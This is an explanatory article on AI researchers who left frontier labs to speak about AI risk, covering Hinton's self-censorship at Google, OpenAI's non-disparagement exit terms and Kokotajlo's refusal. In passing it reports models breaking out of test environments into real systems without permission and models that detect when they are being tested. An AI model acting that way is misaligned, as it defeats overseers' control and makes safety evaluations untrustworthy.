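# Leaving an AI company to speak, publish or advocate freely about AI risk

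## What does it mean to leave an AI company in order to speak?

Since 2023, several researchers have left companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and then warned the public about it. Some said they left so that they could speak, publish or campaign without having to consider how it would affect their employer. Others left for other reasons, and at least one was willing to give up a great deal of money rather than promise to keep quiet. Most came from *frontier labs*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

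What these people are free to say matters to everyone else because much of the evidence about AI risk first appears inside the labs. Labs train and test models before the public can use them, so their staff are usually the first to see what a model can do and how it misbehaves. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the public learned from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, in announcements about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission.

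Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leadership on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) until October 2024, gave a less dramatic example in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He wrote that staff at the frontier labs had come to see that a model performs better if it can compute for longer while answering, not only if it trains for longer, but that analysis of the policy implications had barely begun outside the labs. He expected to lose some information by leaving, but he thought that public sources already justified a sense of urgency and that what the labs had was not far ahead of the products anyone could use. The break-outs of 2026 are harder to reconcile with that view, since nobody could have learned of them by trying out a public chatbot.

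Leaving can also make a person's warnings more credible. Brundage pointed out that many decisions at a frontier lab are up to the people who work there and not to any regulator, so a legislator who wants to know whether a lab is being careful depends a good deal on what those people are willing to say, and on whether they can be believed. A warning that AI is advancing fast can sound like advertising when it comes from someone whose shares go up if investors agree, and Brundage complained that people often dismissed such claims from industry as hype. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation, since he had left before any of his shares there vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, though, so he still had a financial interest in the industry.

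### What keeps employees quiet

Several things can stop an employee of an AI company from speaking, and they don't all work the same way. Ines, a hypothetical researcher at a fictional lab, will serve as an example.

The most common restraint is the *confidentiality agreement*, a promise not to reveal an employer's non-public information. Staff usually sign one when they join, and it continues to bind them after they leave. Two years after quitting, Ines is still not allowed to tell a reporter how well her lab's unreleased model did on a hacking test. Companies have legitimate reasons for these agreements, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping dangerous information from criminals. But a person who is unsure what the agreement covers may find it safest to say nothing about the company at all.

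A *non-disparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise a company, even with true statements drawn from public information. Suppose Ines has signed one and reads in the newspaper that her old lab has halved its safety team. She may not post that she thinks this is a mistake. A confidentiality agreement alone would not stop her, because the news is already public.

Some companies have also forbidden people to mention that the agreement exists, so outsiders cannot tell a former employee who has no complaints from one who has signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the weeks after OpenAI's terms became public, compares this with secret government demands for data. Some companies responded to those demands by stating on their websites that they had never had to reveal a client's data. If that changed, they could delete the statement, and readers would infer that they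 had been forced to reveal data. According to the post, OpenAI had kept hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it, and most other people, including many on its staff at the time, did not know.

Non-disparagement terms often appear in an *exit agreement*, a contract that a company asks a departing employee to sign and that often includes a release of legal claims. On her last afternoon, Ines finds one in her inbox. She has until Friday to sign it, which would mean giving up any right to sue and promising not to criticize the lab.

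Equity usually gives such a document its force. Technology workers often receive most of their pay in shares, in exchange for a lower starting salary, as Business Insider explained. *Vested equity* means shares, or share-like units, that an employee has already earned by working at the company for long enough. *Unvested equity* means shares promised for future service, which the employee normally loses on leaving. Halfway through a four-year grant, Ines owns half her shares and would lose the other half if she quit.

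Employees who leave an AI company forfeit their unvested equity whether or not they plan to criticise it, so this loss is a cost of leaving. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. A company penalises speech itself when it makes someone choose between keeping shares they have already earned and being free to criticise it. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat of this sort "egregious and unusual" when the news site Vox reported on OpenAI's terms in May 2024.

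Even shares that an employee owns outright may be hard to sell, because a private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Holders often have to wait for a *tender offer*, an organised sale of shares. Ines is rich on paper, but she cannot pay off her mortgage until the lab holds a tender offer and lets her take part.

People who stay face other constraints on what they say. *Publication review* is a company's process for approving, changing or blocking what its researchers publish. For example, Ines's paper on models that cheat in tests comes back after three months with the section on her own lab's model removed. *Self-censorship* means holding back a view, without being told to, because voicing it might affect one's employer or career. Ines drafts a post about the risk of human extinction, pictures the headline with her employer's name in it, and deletes the draft.

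Self-censorship is hard to prove because it leaves no document behind, and a leader's anger may be enough to cause it. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had berated Helen Toner, then a board member, over an AI safety paper she coauthored that implicitly criticised the company. If a board member could be treated this way, junior researchers had reason to avoid criticising the company even without a written rule.

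An employee can partly avoid the problem by speaking in a *personal capacity*, which means as an individual and not for the company. But even though Ines writes "views my own" in her profile, the newspaper still calls her a researcher at the lab.

### Four kinds of departure

Cases of people leaving an AI lab and then warning about AI risk fall into four kinds, and an outsider can learn something different from each about speech inside the company. Commentators tend to treat them all alike.

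Some people said they left AI companies to speak freely. The clearest case is Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern chatbots. He announced in May 2023 that he had left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, as DW reported in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

Others, such as Brundage, wanted to publish and do independent policy work. He left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because its limits on publishing had become too much for him, and he planned to do research and advocacy at a nonprofit.

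Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to his page on the forum LessWrong, as quoted by Gizmodo. His freedom to speak became an issue only as he was leaving, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The agreement forbade leavers from criticizing the company for life and put all their vested equity at stake, according to a Vox report excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's site.

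Coxon is one of the people who resigned in protest and spoke out immediately. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and in the same posts accused it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

Only the first two kinds of departure, Hinton's and Brundage's, were made in order to speak. Kokotajlo left because he had stopped trusting OpenAI, and he would presumably have gone even if it had let departing employees speak freely. Neither Huamani nor Mills reported any complaint from Coxon that Anthropic had kept him quiet. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, publicly told Coxon he was right while still working there.

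| Date | Person | Company | Reason given for leaving | Left in order to speak? | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | To talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google | Yes | DW |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time of AGI | No, but he refused a non-disparagement agreement | Gizmodo |
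| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Freedom to publish, independence, and a sense that he had done much of what he set out to do there | Yes, in part | Brundage |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Protest at the race between the labs, which he thought put lives at risk | No, but he spoke at once | Mills |

This classification relies on people's own accounts of why they left, and a person can have more than one motive. Brundage listed several considerations and wrote that he could not easily say which weighed most. Many departures are harder to classify than his. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI late in 2024 and announced it publicly only in January 2025, when he called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) described Adler's fears at length but did not report that he had quit in order to voice them. The fact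 that he spoke out afterwards is weak evidence about why he left.

Other people left and said little. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling systems much smarter than humans, left in 2024. By the time of Nolan's article, he had not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. Outsiders can infer little from such silence. It became somewhat easier to interpret after 23 May 2024, when OpenAI released most of its former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and told them that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Even then, few people publicly confirmed that they were free to talk.

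The four cases in the table are also necessarily people who spoke, so readers cannot tell from them how many colleagues held similar views but kept them private, either inside the labs or after leaving.

### Exit, voice and whistleblowing

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a disappointing organisation. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Loyalty, the third term, is mostly the default of staying put. Adelman's *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, gives the example of a driver who is unhappy with Chevrolet. Buying a Ford instead is exit, and complaining to the sales rep is voice. The two can strengthen each other, since rulers and managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave. Someone who leaves an AI company in order to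 speak uses exit to gain voice. But exit does not always lead to voice. Adelman cites General James Mattis, who resigned as US defence secretary in late 2018 after deep disagreements with President Trump, then refrained from criticising him in public until June 2020. Hirschman had started from the assumption that exit is usually easy, while voice takes time and effort. At a frontier lab, people who leave can lose a fortune in unvested equity as well as their inside view of the company, and those who sign a non-disparagement agreement on the way out also give up the freedom to criticise it.

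Leaving to speak is also different from *whistleblowing*, which means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public, in some cases with legal protection. A whistleblower discloses specific facts. Ines would be one if she sent a regulator internal records showing that her lab had skipped a safety test it had promised to run. Most of the people who have left AI companies to speak have instead given a more general judgement about where the technology is heading. One likely reason is that they signed confidentiality agreements on joining, which make it much safer to give an opinion about a danger than to hand over the documents that would prove it.

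The press and the people concerned use the word "whistleblower" loosely. Hinton told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*), but he was warning about machines that might outsmart people, and he said that Google had acted very responsibly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* groups the OpenAI staff who spoke up in 2024 with Frances Haugen, who copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents and gave them to regulators and the press. The title's question is fair, because a general warning leaves readers to guess what it is based on.

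Axios, too, called Coxon a whistleblower, although he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. He also said that models that detect when someone is testing them are now "just a daily fact" of the work. This remark is harder to classify because he was reporting what he saw on the job, but without a document to support it and without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

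## Why did Geoffrey Hinton say he could not speak freely at Google?

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known person to have left an AI company to talk about its technology, but he has said that Google never told him to keep quiet. He left at the end of April 2023, aged 75, after working there half time for ten years. He spoke to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in the week before the news broke, according to Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, but nobody reported what they discussed.

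The New York Times published an interview with Hinton on 1 May. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) recounts that he told the Times it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing AI, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. The same day, Hinton objected on Twitter that the reporter, Cade Metz, had implied he left Google to criticise it. He said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

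Hinton said he had no grievance against Google. He found it hard to speak freely there because Google had its own chatbot, Bard, so almost anything he said about the dangers of chatbots would reflect on the company, whether or not he named it. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, thanked him for "a decade of contributions" in a statement to CNN.

Hinton used his freedom at once. On the Wednesday he told EmTech Digital, a conference hosted by MIT Technology Review, "I'm sounding the alarm", MIT Sloan reported. By Thursday both Elon Musk and the White House had asked for his advice, according to *'Godfather of A.I.' says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023).

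### The reasons he gave

Hinton had more reasons for leaving than the one in the tweet. In *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview held ten minutes after the Times broke the story, he called his reasons "complicated" and listed three (Lazarus, 2023). He was 75 and found technical work harder because it meant remembering many fine details. He wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been, and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He also said that even if Google did not tell its staff what to say, "there's inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organisation".

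Hinton's second reason was that his praise of Google would be more credible after he left. Listeners learn little when an employee praises his company, because that is what the company wants him to say. Hinton told Lazarus that Google had built chatbots long before its rivals and held them back, until OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft left it no choice but to release its own. His departure made this account easier to believe without proving it. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reported his praise alongside a Bloomberg report in which Google staff alleged "ethical lapses".

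Hinton was blunter with MIT Technology Review, saying he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about how it interacted with Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said. The remark appeared in the Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*

In later interviews, Hinton gave his age as the main reason he left. He told historians of AI at the University of Edinburgh in June 2024 that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. A year later he told the podcast The Diary of a CEO, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post, that he left mainly because he wanted to retire. He said he was making more mistakes when he programmed, which annoyed him, but that he timed his departure so that he could speak freely at the MIT Technology Review conference.

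This is consistent with what he said in 2023, when age came first in the list of reasons he gave Lazarus on the day the news broke. He was probably going to retire soon anyway, and wanting to speak decided when. If so, he gave up less to speak than the headlines suggested, perhaps a few more years of a half-time job. His description of what it was like to speak as a Google employee doesn't depend on how much he gave up.

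### Holding back without being told to

The podcast host, Steven Bartlett, asked Hinton whether he could have talked about AI safety while he was at Google. Hinton said he could have. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, and had said he could do whatever he liked on the subject. But "you kind of censor yourself", he said. Saying things that would damage the company did not feel right to him, "even if you could get away with it".

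Ines did much the same when she deleted her draft. Other employees might pick a milder word or decline an interview, and their managers never learn there was anything to object to. Employees can do this without any rule or threat, because they foresee harm to the firm and would prefer to avoid it.

It is less clear why Hinton held back, because he gave two different reasons. In 2023 he tied the problem to being paid by Google. In 2025 he described something closer to good manners. The difference matters because someone with plenty of money should be less cautious about it, but may feel more loyal the better their employer behaves. Hinton said Google was "very nice" to him and let him work on more or less what he wanted. By his 2025 explanation, treating staff well could make them hold back more.

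Self-censorship also differs from bias, which Brundage hoped to reduce in himself by leaving OpenAI. An employee who censors himself thinks the danger is large but says something vaguer, whereas a biased employee sincerely believes it is small.

When people censor themselves, nobody gives an order, so there is no clause to leak and no manager to question. OpenAI could write to former employees to release them from its exit terms, but Hinton had made no such promise for Google to release him from. He probably could not list everything he left unsaid, because people drop many such remarks before putting them into words. Outsiders have to rely on the speaker's own account, usually given after he has left the company.

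For the same reason, better contracts would not solve the problem. Suppose Ines's lab removes every restriction except the one on trade secrets, and promises in writing never to punish anyone for a public opinion. She no longer has to fear for her job or her vested equity. But she knows her post about extinction could embarrass the friend who runs the safety team, and her shares will lose value if customers are scared off. She still wants to avoid hurting the lab, and the promise doesn't change that. Hinton felt constrained even though what Google told him was already generous.

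Hinton's freedom to do whatever he liked on AI safety at Google may not have included telling a television audience that the company's products might help to end humanity. He seems to have thought he could get away with saying a good deal, but he never tested it.

### Does his account hold up?

Hinton may have held back in one interview he gave while still employed by Google. In March 2023, CBS asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity. "It's not inconceivable," he replied, according to Smithsonian Magazine. "That's all I'll say." Weeks later he told Lazarus there was "a significant chance" of it. When Lazarus pressed him for a number, he gave what he called a very sloppy version of an argument from Pascal: if you have two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, you should say 50 per cent.

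His opinions were changing quickly at the time, which may explain some of the difference. He told Bartlett that his alarm came from a "eureka month or two", prompted by ChatGPT, by a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny, and by his realisation that digital systems share what they learn far better than brains do. But ChatGPT and the joke-explaining model both predate the CBS interview, and "That's all I'll say" sounds as if he had more to say, though it is only one remark.

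He did voice concerns about AI publicly while he was at Google. In the same round of CBS interviews he said that nobody should want "some big for-profit companies to decide what is true", a description that fits Google. He also said that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that computers might soon come up with ways to improve themselves. In 2021 he had told graduating students in Mumbai that autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, which he then thought was a very long way off. By the spring of 2023 people could tell from his public remarks that he was worried, but until May he held back how likely he thought the worst outcome was.

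Another reason for doubt is that Hinton had little to lose, as he had no career left to protect. He told Bartlett that he joined Google at 65 because he needed several million dollars to be sure that his son, who has learning difficulties, would never end up homeless. Google paid $44 million for the company he had founded with two students, and after ten years there he could say that his children had enough money.

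If Hinton watched his words even though he was rich and at the end of his career, younger employees with mortgages and unvested equity probably watch theirs more closely. But if he held back out of loyalty to a company that had treated him well for a decade, newer employees may feel much less of that loyalty. The first argument seems stronger because newer employees also have financial reasons to keep quiet, but Hinton's testimony isn't enough to settle the question. Bartlett offered some second-hand support, saying that people still in the industry often told him things in private that they hesitated to say openly. Hinton answered that he had an advantage over them because he was older and unemployed.

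Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, criticised Hinton more harshly. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for US military drones, and left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, but Google says she chose to go. She said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that she had seen no solidarity from Hinton when colleagues such as Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell took real risks to object to what Google was doing. She argued that people who say nothing while a company retaliates against critics are "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns".

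Hinton may also have stayed out of those disputes because he thought Gebru's concerns were less important than his own. He told CNN that they were less "existentially serious." Even so, Whittaker's criticism exposes a gap in his account. Hinton described censoring himself out of politeness, and Google was unlikely to fire him. His junior colleagues had watched Google fire Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper, and in 2022 fire an engineer who had claimed that an unreleased AI system was sentient. Google said that the engineer had broken its employment and data security policies. Some junior colleagues surely kept quiet out of fear, and stronger protections might have helped them.

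Whittaker also responded to Hinton's remark that it is easier to voice concerns if you leave first. She agreed, but doubted that speaking out after leaving was more effective, because employees who stay can refuse together to do the work. Hinton gained an audience by leaving, but that did not give him the power to stop a project inside Google.

### What he has done with his independence

At first Hinton had almost nothing bad to say about Google. By April 2025 he was criticising the big AI companies for lobbying for less regulation when there was already hardly any, and thought they should spend something like a third of their computing power on safety research. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* added that he seemed particularly disappointed with Google for reversing its stance on military uses of AI. He still told Bartlett that the company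 had behaved very responsibly, but his explanation of its early caution had become less flattering: he said it had possibly held its chatbots back because it worried about its reputation.

In 2026 Hinton discussed the industry's motives at a talk in New York. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reported him saying that if he had stock options and wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly, he would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", but that if he cared about the future of humanity, he would place lots of different bets on developing AI that was better disposed towards people. He probably would not have been comfortable saying this while employed by Google. But his departure does not fully explain why he could say it, since Google's military policy and the industry had also changed in the meantime.

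He has stayed on good terms with his old colleagues. In 2025, he held a public conversation with Jeff Dean at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. That fits his claim that he never had a quarrel with Google. It may also mean he still feels some of the old reluctance, which outsiders could not detect.

Hinton has put most of his effort into warning that AI might escape human control. He told the Edinburgh historians that he concentrated on this threat because people already recognised the others, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. In June 2024 he endorsed an open letter in which current and former lab employees asked for more freedom to warn the public. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics that October, and in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* he said he wished he had worried about the existential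 threat sooner.

He also co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, a Canadian organisation that has hosted the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto since 2024. Paul Christiano gave the third annual lectures on 9 to 11 November 2026. He is a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The nominating committee includes Hinton and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to make sure it stayed under control.

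## How did OpenAI's exit terms restrict criticism, and what did refusing them cost?

Hinton was careful about what he said while at Google, though no contract required it. People who left OpenAI had a contract that restricted what they could say, and until May 2024 hardly anyone outside the company knew its terms.

That month Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned within days of each other. Leike's whole announcement was "I resigned." He didn't explain why until that Friday, when he wrote that he feared OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety. Former employees were not talking, so outsiders wondered about firings and secret projects. Also that Friday, Piper (2024) gave a more ordinary explanation for the silence in a Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI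 asked departing employees to sign, which banned them from criticizing the company for life and threatened their vested equity. Five days later Vox published a second article based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and it soon posted key ones in full.

### How the paperwork worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of a holding company called Aestas Management Company. Under section 4 of the contract that came with each grant, anyone who left had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is usually just a promise not to sue, so new recruits who read the section closely probably weren't concerned by it.

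OpenAI repeated the 60-day condition when employees resigned. The exit letter that Vox published (OpenAI, 2024) also confirmed the resignation, explained the final pay cheque and asked for the key card and laptop back. The restrictions on speech were in a separate document called a General Release, which had 25 numbered paragraphs, two of them blank.

Under paragraph 24, the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. Vox found this deadline in two people's documents. Someone who missed it still had most of the 60 days left, but had nothing to sign unless OpenAI sent another copy. When one departing employee asked for an extra week to review the papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI required the signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said the company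 was just following the rules. Paragraph 9 required employees to declare that they were signing without duress and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

In return, OpenAI offered only to let employees keep the units they had already earned (paragraph 1). It offered no severance pay.

### What signers could no longer say

Employees promised in paragraph 14 not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. Even true statements could count. The promise had no end date, which is why Piper described it as lifelong. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and equity holders, so read literally, it covered derogatory remarks about an individual investor.

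The wording about harming OpenAI's reputation left some room for argument. A former researcher who described a flaw in an OpenAI paper at a conference could have argued that she was trying to improve the science, but she would have been risking most of her savings. Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back her equity, charge her for its lawyers and claim damages for any loss. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* points out that this liability had no upper limit. The same post describes the agreement as a ban on anything that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. That only slightly overstates the wording, because leavers also promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers or prospective employees, and talking a friend out of taking a job there might have broken that promise.

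In paragraph 10, signers agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever", which made it hard to ask others what they meant. Signers could tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, which meant a spouse or partner, parents and children, but not siblings. If any of these people told someone else, the former employee was liable.

Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. Strictly, the paragraph covers the terms and the money, not the fact of having signed. In practice the difference is small, because signers can't say they promised not to criticise OpenAI without revealing one of the terms.

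Suppose Ines had signed OpenAI's form when she left her lab. A friend with a job offer from the lab asks what she thinks of its safety work. Ines thinks it is poor, so she changes the subject, and she can't explain why. The friend may well conclude that she has no complaints. Because of her promise, he would then miss her criticism and also come away with a better opinion of the lab than she has.

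People who signed the form could still file a charge with a state or federal agency, give it information or take part in an investigation. They also kept any rights that American labour law did not let them sign away, and could talk about sexual harassment. In exchange for their units, they gave up legal claims that had already arisen, including whistleblowing claims where the law allowed them to, and any money they might have received from OpenAI through an agency's case. The form had no such exception for talking to journalists, other researchers or the public. These were the people most worth telling for someone worried about where the technology was heading, because hardly any agency had the job of supervising frontier AI in 2024.

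The exit terms required disputes to go to private arbitration in San Francisco, although either side could ask a court for an injunction. The public might therefore not have found out if OpenAI had ever pursued a former employee for criticising it.

### Why the threat to vested equity was unusual

Companies often pay departing employees to keep quiet. A user of the forum LessWrong explained during the affair that companies usually offer extra severance pay for signing an agreement, and that the sum is much smaller than the employee's unvested equity. Employees who refuse keep what they have earned but don't get the extra pay.

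OpenAI's terms put employees' vested equity at risk, which startup employees tend to assume a company can't take back, just as it can't take back salary it has already paid. Suppose Ines earned $300,000 a year in salary and $500,000 a year in units, and left her lab after two years. If the lab offered her three months' salary for her silence, refusing would cost her $75,000, whereas refusing terms like OpenAI's would cost her $1 million in units.

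The same LessWrong user had at first assumed that OpenAI could not be doing this. He suggested that a former employee who said he had given up equity probably meant unvested equity, which he would have lost by quitting anyway. The user later added a correction that called OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

OpenAI could also make the units worthless in practice without cancelling them. Vox described a former employee who declined to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. In new documents, the company dropped its threat to cancel his equity but told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them.

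OpenAI based this on the holding company's incorporation documents, which gave it absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer and allowed it to reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed. The former employees who talked to Vox were not much reassured when OpenAI backed away from one threat, because it still had others. A court might not have enforced any of these terms, but someone with a week to decide could hardly count on that.

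### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after about two years there. He received the exit papers after he had left. He and his wife discussed them for a month or two and consulted lawyers before he decided not to sign.

Kokotajlo explained his refusal on LessWrong, where the user simeon_c had called it a public service. Asked how much money it had cost, he said he wasn't sure how to value the equity, but that it would probably have been at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was counting the equity as part of that net worth, so by his estimate the family gave up at least $85 for every $15 it kept.

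Kokotajlo was prepared to lose equity that made up 85 per cent of his family's wealth. TIME put the equity at approximately $2 million, which would make the rest of what they owned worth roughly $350,000. Kokotajlo has since put the share nearer to 80 per cent, which would make the remainder about $500,000. These figures are rough because the value of units in a private company is uncertain until somebody buys them. He told the forum that the family was doing fine and asked people not to worry.

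When he refused, he wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in future, but wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and was "a bit scared of media attention". He had no particular accusation he was desperate to publish, but was ready to give up a fortune in case he ever had something to say. His uncertainty also shows why the agreement would have been so hard to evaluate in a week, since employees had to decide what their silence was worth before they knew what OpenAI would do next.

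Refusing did not make him completely free to speak, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied.

In a later interview he said he had also resigned because he wanted more freedom to publish. He had been writing scenarios of how AI might develop over the next few years, and OpenAI had kept them internal. He still gave distrust of the company as his main reason, but this second reason suggests that limits on speech had mattered to him before he saw the exit papers, and that his case is closer to Brundage's than his 2024 posts made it look.

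Other LessWrong users disagreed about whether the sacrifice was sensible. One asked whether Kokotajlo would have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another replied that people who had signed such agreements with a leading AI company should not hold leadership positions in AI safety or work on policy, and that Kokotajlo's future work was worth more than the money. That reply depends a good deal on how well Kokotajlo's later work turned out, but it raises a drawback of signing that someone thinking only about the equity might miss, which is that a person who cannot criticise OpenAI makes a poor adviser to anyone trying to regulate it.

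simeon_c wanted donors to pay back some of what refusers lost, so that the next person would find it easier to refuse. A different user thought it would be better to fund a lawsuit. Donors could only help people who knew about the offer, whereas a court ruling that OpenAI could not take vested equity would protect everyone who left. It would also avoid leaving OpenAI with the money while somebody else covered the loss. Events overtook both ideas.

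Kokotajlo kept his equity, though some accounts give the impression that he lost $2 million. Piper reported on 17 May that he had to surrender it, which he also believed at the time. Within a week OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, and he has since confirmed that he got the money. He expected to lose it when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still good evidence of how much he cared about being able to criticise the company. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later worked with him, made this point when they appeared together on a podcast in April 2025 (Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*). Alexander said that people say it's hard to trust anyone in AI because they all have a financial stake in it, whereas Kokotajlo had "attempted to sacrifice millions of dollars" to say what he believed.

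Few people appear to have refused to sign. OpenAI was not prepared for anyone to refuse, according to Alexander, and Vox found that most former employees gave in under the pressure. The man who consulted a lawyer held out at least for a while. Vox did not name him, so he may have been Kokotajlo. OpenAI mentioned people who "didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that there were several, but nobody has published a number.

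### What Altman knew, and what OpenAI changed

After Piper's first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Altman repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity, but he admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, which he said should never have been there. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have. He said any former employee who had signed one of the old agreements and was worried could contact him. A LessWrong user noticed that this offer left out people like Kokotajlo, who had not signed.

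OpenAI probably never took back anyone's units, since no former employee has said that it did. But that is a weak defence, because OpenAI wanted signatures and had no reason to carry out the threat as long as people signed. Vox also pointed out that the company could have kept someone out of every tender offer and still truthfully said that it had clawed nothing back. Asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that OpenAI did not expect that to change, which fell short of the commitment Vox asked for.

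The claim of ignorance is harder to judge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the exit agreements to at least 2017. The two dates could both be right if the agreements first included only the promise not to criticize the company and the threat to equity was added later.

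Against these statements Vox set the signatures on the documents:

| Document | What it let OpenAI do | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Exit letter, 2024 | Make vested units depend on a release signed within 60 days | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| General Release, 2024 | Forbid criticism, and recover the units after a breach | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
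| Incorporation documents of the holding company, April 2023 | Cancel vested units in some cases, and decide who could sell | Sam Altman |

The documents don't prove that Altman knew about the condition, though Gizmodo took them to suggest it. Chief executives sign many long legal documents, and he may have signed these without reading them or without understanding what they meant for someone who resigned. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted his signature. The excuse is weaker for Kwon, a lawyer whose name was on a short letter that stated the condition in plain English. Kokotajlo has said he thinks Altman probably knew, and that if he didn't, people close to him did, which seems about right. Staff were enforcing the condition by email that spring, so at the very least Altman had not asked how OpenAI persuaded nearly everyone who left to sign.

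OpenAI reversed the policy in its 23 May memo to former employees. In a statement published by Quartz, it also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and released people from the ones they had signed "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The memo's assurance about vested units covered people who had refused to sign, whom Altman's first offer had left out. OpenAI also said it would stop enforcing promises not to recruit its staff.

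In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the former employee. OpenAI made no such promise in the General Release, so people who had signed the standard form were no longer bound by their own promise not to criticise the company. The exception covered people with a different agreement, probably one that someone had negotiated for them. These people are more likely to have been senior, so some of those who knew most about how OpenAI made decisions may have stayed bound. OpenAI has not said how many people the exception covered.

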